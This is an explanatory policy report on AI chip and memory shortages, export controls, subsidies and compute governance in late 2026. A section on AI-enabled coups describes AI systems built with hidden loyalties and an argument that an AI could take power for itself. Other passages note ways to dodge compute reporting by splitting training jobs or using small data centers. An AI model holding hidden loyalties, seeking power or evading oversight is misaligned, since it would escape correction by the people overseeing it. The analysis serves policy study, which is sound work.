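Congress may soon put stricter chip controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, and the bill still needed to pass both houses and get the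 president's signature.

Faisal describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also cover remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

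The MATCH Act matters most for memory because CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, needs foreign machines to expand and to keep its existing lines running. Negotiators softened the section on repairs, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

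Tracking is meant to stop smuggling, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3. But the Chip Security Act leaves much to the Commerce Department. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic audits would satisfy that requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. Surprise inspections or reliable software location checks would avoid this problem.

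China called the measures a threat to global supply chains when they were added to the bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Subsidies, tariffs and diplomacy

#### South Korea

South Korea's government acts partly as a broker for its memory makers. OpenAI signed its letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025, when Sam Altman visited the country's president. The government also led the San Francisco summit that accompanied the $950 billion of announcements in July 2026.

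South Korea also wants AI chips in return for its memory. On October 31, 2025, Nvidia said it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 for government projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. Neither side called this a trade for memory, but few other governments have as much to offer Nvidia.

Subsidies come mainly through taxes. In February 2025, South Korea raised its tax credit for large companies' investments in chip factories from 15% to 20%. SK hynix has approved spending 54.3 trillion won on two new factories. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth almost 11 trillion won. The company earned far more than that in a single quarter of 2026, so the credit probably affects where it builds more than whether it builds.

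#### Japan

Japan pays companies directly. In September 2025, its economy ministry offered Micron up to 500 billion yen toward a 1.5 trillion yen investment in Hiroshima, where Micron plans to make HBM. The law behind these grants requires recipients to keep producing for at least ten years and to respond to requests for more output when supply is tight. Japan therefore gets a domestic factory but only a weak claim on its output, because a plant already running at full capacity can't produce more on request.

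#### The United States

The United States uses both subsidies and threats. In December 2024, it awarded Micron about $6.2 billion for factories in Idaho and New York, and SK hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. A 2025 law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%, but only for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. The deadline gives companies a strong reason to break ground early, though they can still delay the expensive tools.

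In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said memory makers could build in America or pay a 100% tariff. Such a tariff would raise US prices right away, while a new factory takes about three years.

How much a tariff on memory raises US prices depends on where else the memory can be sold. Suppose US buyers take half of the world's memory, total supply is fixed, and each 10% rise in price reduces purchases by about 2% everywhere. A 100% tariff would then raise the price US buyers pay by about 43% and lower the price for other buyers by about 28%. US purchases would fall by 7%, and that memory would go to other countries. Sellers would bear part of the tariff's cost, but equipping data centers would still become more expensive in the United States than elsewhere.

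Much of the memory enters the US inside finished servers, so the tariff's effect would depend on whether it covered servers too. Exemptions for companies that build US factories would also reduce the effect.

### Concentration in South Korea and Taiwan

Samsung and SK hynix earned 83% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they make their HBM dies in South Korea. TSMC makes most of the processor dies in Taiwan and does nearly all CoWoS packaging. An AI chip needs parts from both places, so a long stoppage in either would halt most of the world's production. If each place had an independent 2% chance of a major disruption in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 4%.

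Micron is only a partial backup because it makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so a crisis in Taiwan could stop part of its memory output along with TSMC's chip production. After an earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, Micron said it would lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply. Inventories can cover a loss of that size, but DRAM makers held only about three weeks of supply in December 2025, which wouldn't last long in a war or blockade.

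Subsidies outside Korea won't soon reduce dependence on Korean memory production. Samsung and SK hynix are building their largest new factories in South Korea, and Micron's new US factories are due to start up between 2027 and 2030. SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package high-bandwidth memory using dies from Korea, so it doesn't protect against a stoppage in Korea.

Concentration also has advantages. Suppliers, engineers and repair crews are close together, and SK hynix could extend its Cheongju plant much faster than it could have built one abroad. During a shortage, a government that insists on domestic production may wait longer for memory.

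### Options for countries without suppliers

Most countries have no large producer of memory or AI chips. Buying memory wouldn't help them much, since they would still need a chip designer and TSMC to use it. They can realistically buy finished systems, rent capacity, or let foreign companies build data centers in exchange for a reserved share of the capacity.

The United Kingdom bought its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI, for £225 million. The system, which opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a processor similar to an H100. The government can decide which researchers use it, and a cloud company can't raise the price or give the chips to another customer. But it has only about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and its chips will become outdated.

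India mostly pays for access to chips that private companies own. By December 2025, its national AI program had signed up providers with more than 38,000 GPUs, which start-ups and researchers could rent for about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour after subsidies. This approach gives India access to more chips for its initial spending and leaves the owners with the risk that the chips become outdated. It also leaves India more exposed to rising rental prices, since the government would have to pay larger subsidies or support fewer users.

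Several countries could also order together and offer a supplier the kind of large, long-term commitment that hyperscalers make. The European Union announced a similar plan in February 2025, for several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Joint orders take time to negotiate, however, so the group could lose its place in Nvidia's queue.

The November 2026 rule added US license requirements for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian state company would therefore need a license to buy AI chips, while an American cloud company could bring the same chips into Malaysia without one. This has made it easier for these five countries to rent computing capacity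 from an American company than to own the chips.

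## What concentrated computing capacity means for the oversight of AI

To oversee AI, a government has to find out what developers are building and be able to stop work it considers too dangerous. Both tasks are easier when a few companies own most of the AI chips, but those companies also gain influence over the governments that supervise them. The memory shortage strengthens both effects because it favors the largest buyers.

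### How concentration helps

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known case for using hardware to govern AI. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it and no government can take it back. They argue that compute is easier to control for four reasons:

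- Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Very few companies make the most important parts.

Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

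The last point has held up well, and ownership of the chips is concentrated too. A law that bound only the five hyperscalers would cover about 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

But it would reveal little about what the chips are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, and Google DeepMind probably uses less than half of the chips Google has running. A regulator would also need cloud companies to identify their large customers and report how much they use, much as banks do. Cloud companies already track usage because they bill by the chip-hour. Sastry and colleagues point out that usage figures can rule out a large training run without anyone reading the customer's data.

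Subletting can lead to double counting. If a neocloud rents 100,000 chips to Microsoft and Microsoft rents them to OpenAI, the two companies' reports add up to 200,000 chips unless they identify the hardware. Customers can also avoid reporting rules by splitting their work among cloud companies. If each company must report any job above 10^26 operations, a developer could run 4 × 10^25 at each of three companies without triggering a report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) compares this to splitting bank transactions to stay under a reporting limit, and suggests audits of organizations suspected of hiding their purchases.

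Sastry and colleagues would have regulators decide who gets access to computing capacity, because a cloud company has a financial reason to approve too many customers. In a shortage, the company may also want to refuse a customer whose AI models compete with its own, and it could use a safety rule as an excuse.

The small number of leading developers also makes oversight easier. There are roughly five, so a government agency could test their models itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The practical limit is the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency that tests AI models.

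### How concentration hurts

#### Political influence

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

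The episode shows that a leading developer can get its own text to lawmakers, and that critics can push back once they see it. Its connection to compute is indirect. Companies lobby in every industry, and those made up of many small firms can do so effectively through trade associations. Scarce chips add to the influence of a few AI companies mainly by making it harder for new competitors, with different interests, to grow.

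#### Outside checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, points out that independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research rely on whatever access they can negotiate.

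Evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, however many chips they have, so spreading chips more widely wouldn't solve this problem. A law can require developers to give that access no matter who owns the hardware, and it is easier to enforce when there are fewer developers.

#### Dependence

A government that runs its own services on a company's models or data centers may hesitate to shut that company down. In a shortage, the government also can't easily switch to another supplier.

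So far, governments have also had power over the companies. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in 2026 at the US government's request. OpenAI released the models broadly in July, after the administration agreed. The process was quick, and it was possible because officials had only one company to persuade. But the arrangement was informal, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and gave officials a lot of discretion over a private company.

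#### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider the most extreme danger. People who want to seize a country illegally have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. The report describes three ways it could happen:

- Leaders replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
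- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people then rely on.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Concentrated computing capacity matters most for exclusive access to AI, because the number of chips a group has limits how many copies of a model it can run. Someone who stole a leading model but had few chips could do much less with it than its developer could.

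No developer is close to a monopoly on compute. Even OpenAI used only about 11% of the compute running at the end of 2025, and it rented this from several companies that could cut it off. This is reassuring about a plot by a developer's executives, but less so about one led by a head of government, who might be able to order the cloud companies to cooperate. A small share of the world's compute could also be enough for a plot to succeed if one developer's models were far ahead.

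Another reply is that having more developers creates more groups that could misuse AI or lose control of it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* linked these two dangers, arguing that a coup would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't use many people to watch them.

No one is known to have attempted such a coup, so the case rests on assumptions about what future AI could do. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to advanced systems for several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one company. These measures are compatible with a few large owners holding the chips, provided that outsiders can inspect what those owners do. As of December 2026, no US federal law gives outsiders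 that right.

### Memory as a point of control

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so governments could try to track AI chips through their memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, getting every new chip into such a site, and finding chips that are already hidden. Tracking memory would help get new chips into monitored sites. In the worst case, governments could halt production, because so few companies make HBM, advanced processors and the machines that print those processors.

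Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, six track chip production, and three include inspections of chip factories. None of the categories they list is specific to memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes close. It proposes a registry in which chip factories and semiconductor suppliers would report their output and sales to an international body, which could carry out surprise audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records, mainly from chip designers and server makers.

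#### What counting memory could verify

Reports from memory makers would provide a check on chip designers' reports. Suppose memory makers ship 8 million HBM stacks in a year, and chip designers report making 990,000 chips with eight stacks each. Those chips would use 7.92 million stacks, leaving 80,000 unaccounted for, which would be enough for 10,000 undeclared chips.

But 80,000 is only 1% of the total, and stocks of parts can change by more than that. About 9% of the HBM supplied in late 2025 went into Nvidia's inventory alone. Inspectors would have to count warehouse stocks and failed packages very accurately, or give each stack a serial number and track it to a particular chip.

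They would also have to check that the memory stayed in its package. A registry that tracked each stack only until it was packaged would have missed the removable HBM that intermediaries sent to Huawei on cheap processors.

Counting HBM can't show where a chip is, who rents it or what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and block access through the cloud, but that the controls don't provide these abilities.

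Recent congressional hearings show why a seller's own count of its chips isn't enough. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 that he hadn't known the company's chips were reaching China through a firm called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

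#### What would weaken it

Millions of chips would already be in use when a new registry began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. These totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips probably differs. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

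Hidden chips are harder to find when fewer are needed for a violation. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would take just under ten months to do 10^26 operations, a common threshold in AI laws. A group could therefore use a building near the limit of satellite detection to train a model that such a law counts as "frontier". Newer chips do more per watt, so the same building can hold more computing capacity each year.

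More efficient training has a similar effect. If better methods halved the compute needed for a particular ability every year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators could keep watching the few developers that build them. This works for dangers that appear first in the leading models, but not for specialized models or for abilities that remain dangerous once they take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4.

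Countries outside an agreement could also use memory that the three makers don't control, such as Huawei's stockpile and CXMT's own HBM, or chips that don't need HBM.

Tracking HBM is therefore most useful as a second source of information about new chips, and only while three companies dominate the market. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reaches a similar conclusion about tracking in general. It also suggests registering hardware with more than a certain amount of memory. It concludes that no single method would stop a determined state, but that several together could expose it.

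Records of who buys how much HBM would also create a risk for the companies, because they would reveal chip designers' production plans, and a leak could help competitors or foreign spies.

### Does scarcity slow dangerous progress?

A memory shortage works somewhat like an official limit on chip production. Sastry and colleagues considered such a limit as a way to slow AI development, and warned that it would raise prices without letting the government choose who gets the chips.

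Suppose the world starts with 100 units of compute, and the leading developers use 20. The total triples in a normal year but only doubles in a shortage year.

| | Start | After a normal year | After a year of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Leading developers | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 240 | 140 |

If the leading developers can outbid others and still triple their compute, the shortage doesn't slow them, while everyone else has 42% less compute than they would have had without it. If all users lost the same proportion instead, the leaders would have 40 units and be about four and a half months behind their usual growth.

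The real effect is probably between these two. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, when HBM was already scarce, which suggests that scarcity mainly affected other users. But Anthropic ran short in 2026 and paid heavily for short-term capacity, so money doesn't always solve the problem quickly. Shortages also encourage developers to find methods that use less memory, which they will keep using after supply recovers. A shortage may therefore delay dangerous abilities by months, but it is a poor substitute for a safety policy because it slows harmless and dangerous projects alike.

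#### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers inside a developer compete for chips with colleagues who serve customers or build the next model. Developers don't publish how they divide their capacity. In one known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a team working on how to control AI smarter than humans 20% of the compute it had secured. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much.

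Outside researchers usually have to rent chips, and renting even 64 H100s for a month costs more than many university groups can afford. Much useful research needs far fewer chips because it can be done on small open-weight models. For research on the newest models, permission to examine them is often harder to get than chips. Cheaper computing would therefore help outside researchers most if it came with a right to examine those models.

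### Comparing the remedies

#### Public compute

Governments can buy or rent chips for researchers who can't afford them. The US has tried this through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, and Britain through its Isambard-AI supercomputer. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving priority to work that reduces risks, such as defenses against cyberattacks.

The amounts so far are tiny. One percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 29 systems the size of Isambard-AI. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $1.40 an hour to own and run an H100, that capacity would cost about $2 billion a year. During a shortage, buying it would also leave fewer chips for others, possibly including the smaller companies that governments want to help. Renting part of the hyperscalers' existing capacity would be faster, but it would make the government more dependent on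 them.

#### Access rules and reporting thresholds

Rules for cloud companies cost much less and don't require new chips. A regulator could require developers to submit an audit of their model before renting a large amount of compute, and could order the cloud company to cut off customers that break the rules. Sastry and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers that host illegal drug markets.

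Regulators can use reporting thresholds to identify whom to watch. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends a lower threshold for data centers than the order set, along with inspections to check that reports are accurate. A lower threshold covers a larger number of dangerous projects, but it also requires more harmless ones to file reports.

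#### Limits on ownership

A government could cap the share of the world's AI compute that any one company owns. If a 20% cap had applied at the end of 2025, Google would have had to give up about a million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have been unaffected because it owned almost no compute. A cap on the compute a company uses would cover OpenAI, but enforcing it would require the same customer reports as the access rules.

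Separating cloud companies from AI developers would deal more directly with the conflict of interest that arises when Google supplies Anthropic with computing capacity. It would also give regulators more companies to supervise, and neither measure would produce more chips.

#### Emergency allocation

The most forceful option is for the state to decide who gets new chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve" that would buy most or all advanced chips at market prices and then sell or lease them. It could review the risks every six months and, for example, fill only half of each order if AI was advancing too quickly. Because chipmakers would still receive the full price, they would keep their incentive to build factories, whereas a quota would weaken it.

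The US could start with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government place orders that suppliers must fill first. The act would be easier to apply to finished chips than to memory, because Samsung and SK hynix make most high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, while Nvidia is an American company that has already reserved a large part of their output.

A reserve would solve the quota's main problem, since officials could choose who gets chips. But this would also give them enormous power over a whole industry. A head of government could more easily stage the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, unless an independent body ran the reserve and courts could review its decisions.

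### US bills and voluntary commitments in late 2026

Three bills before Congress in early December would create a new regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced | Introduced |
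| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | Developers need approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on inputs to development | CAISI could set them | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the act would also require developers to report incidents and let states adopt stronger rules.

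It also comes closest to governing compute. CAISI could limit how fast developers' models gain abilities, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include chips. In a shortage, other companies would quickly take any chips that a limited developer gave up, so the rule would slow the most advanced projects only if it covered every company capable of running them.

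Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would apply from about the end of 2028, after some of the new memory factories are due to open. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, there would be about five times as much by then as when the bill passed.

The FRONTIER Act covers companies based partly on the compute they use and partly on their revenue and spending. According to Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the act's basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. In a shortage, rising chip prices can push a company over the spending threshold without any increase in its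 computing capacity.

The July summary lists duties for AI developers and their auditors but none for memory makers, chip designers or companies that only rent out chips. State laws also leave these companies out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and laws in California and New York take that approach. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

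Two other federal bills touch on hardware. One, announced in Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. Developers that rent their chips might need help from cloud companies to do this reliably. The other, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asks for proposals on continuous monitoring of AI hardware, according to Congress.wiki. The research institute MIRI notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the bill also allows for nationalization as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

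The voluntary commitments cover safety inside companies. The White House has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters lists six companies that agreed, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not on the list, although they own a large share of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

Neither these commitments nor the three main bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would increase the supply of memory or decide who gets scarce chips. Congress is dealing with chip supply separately, through the export measures in the defense bill. That bill's location tracking could become the start of a chip registry, but it would cover only exported chips, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.
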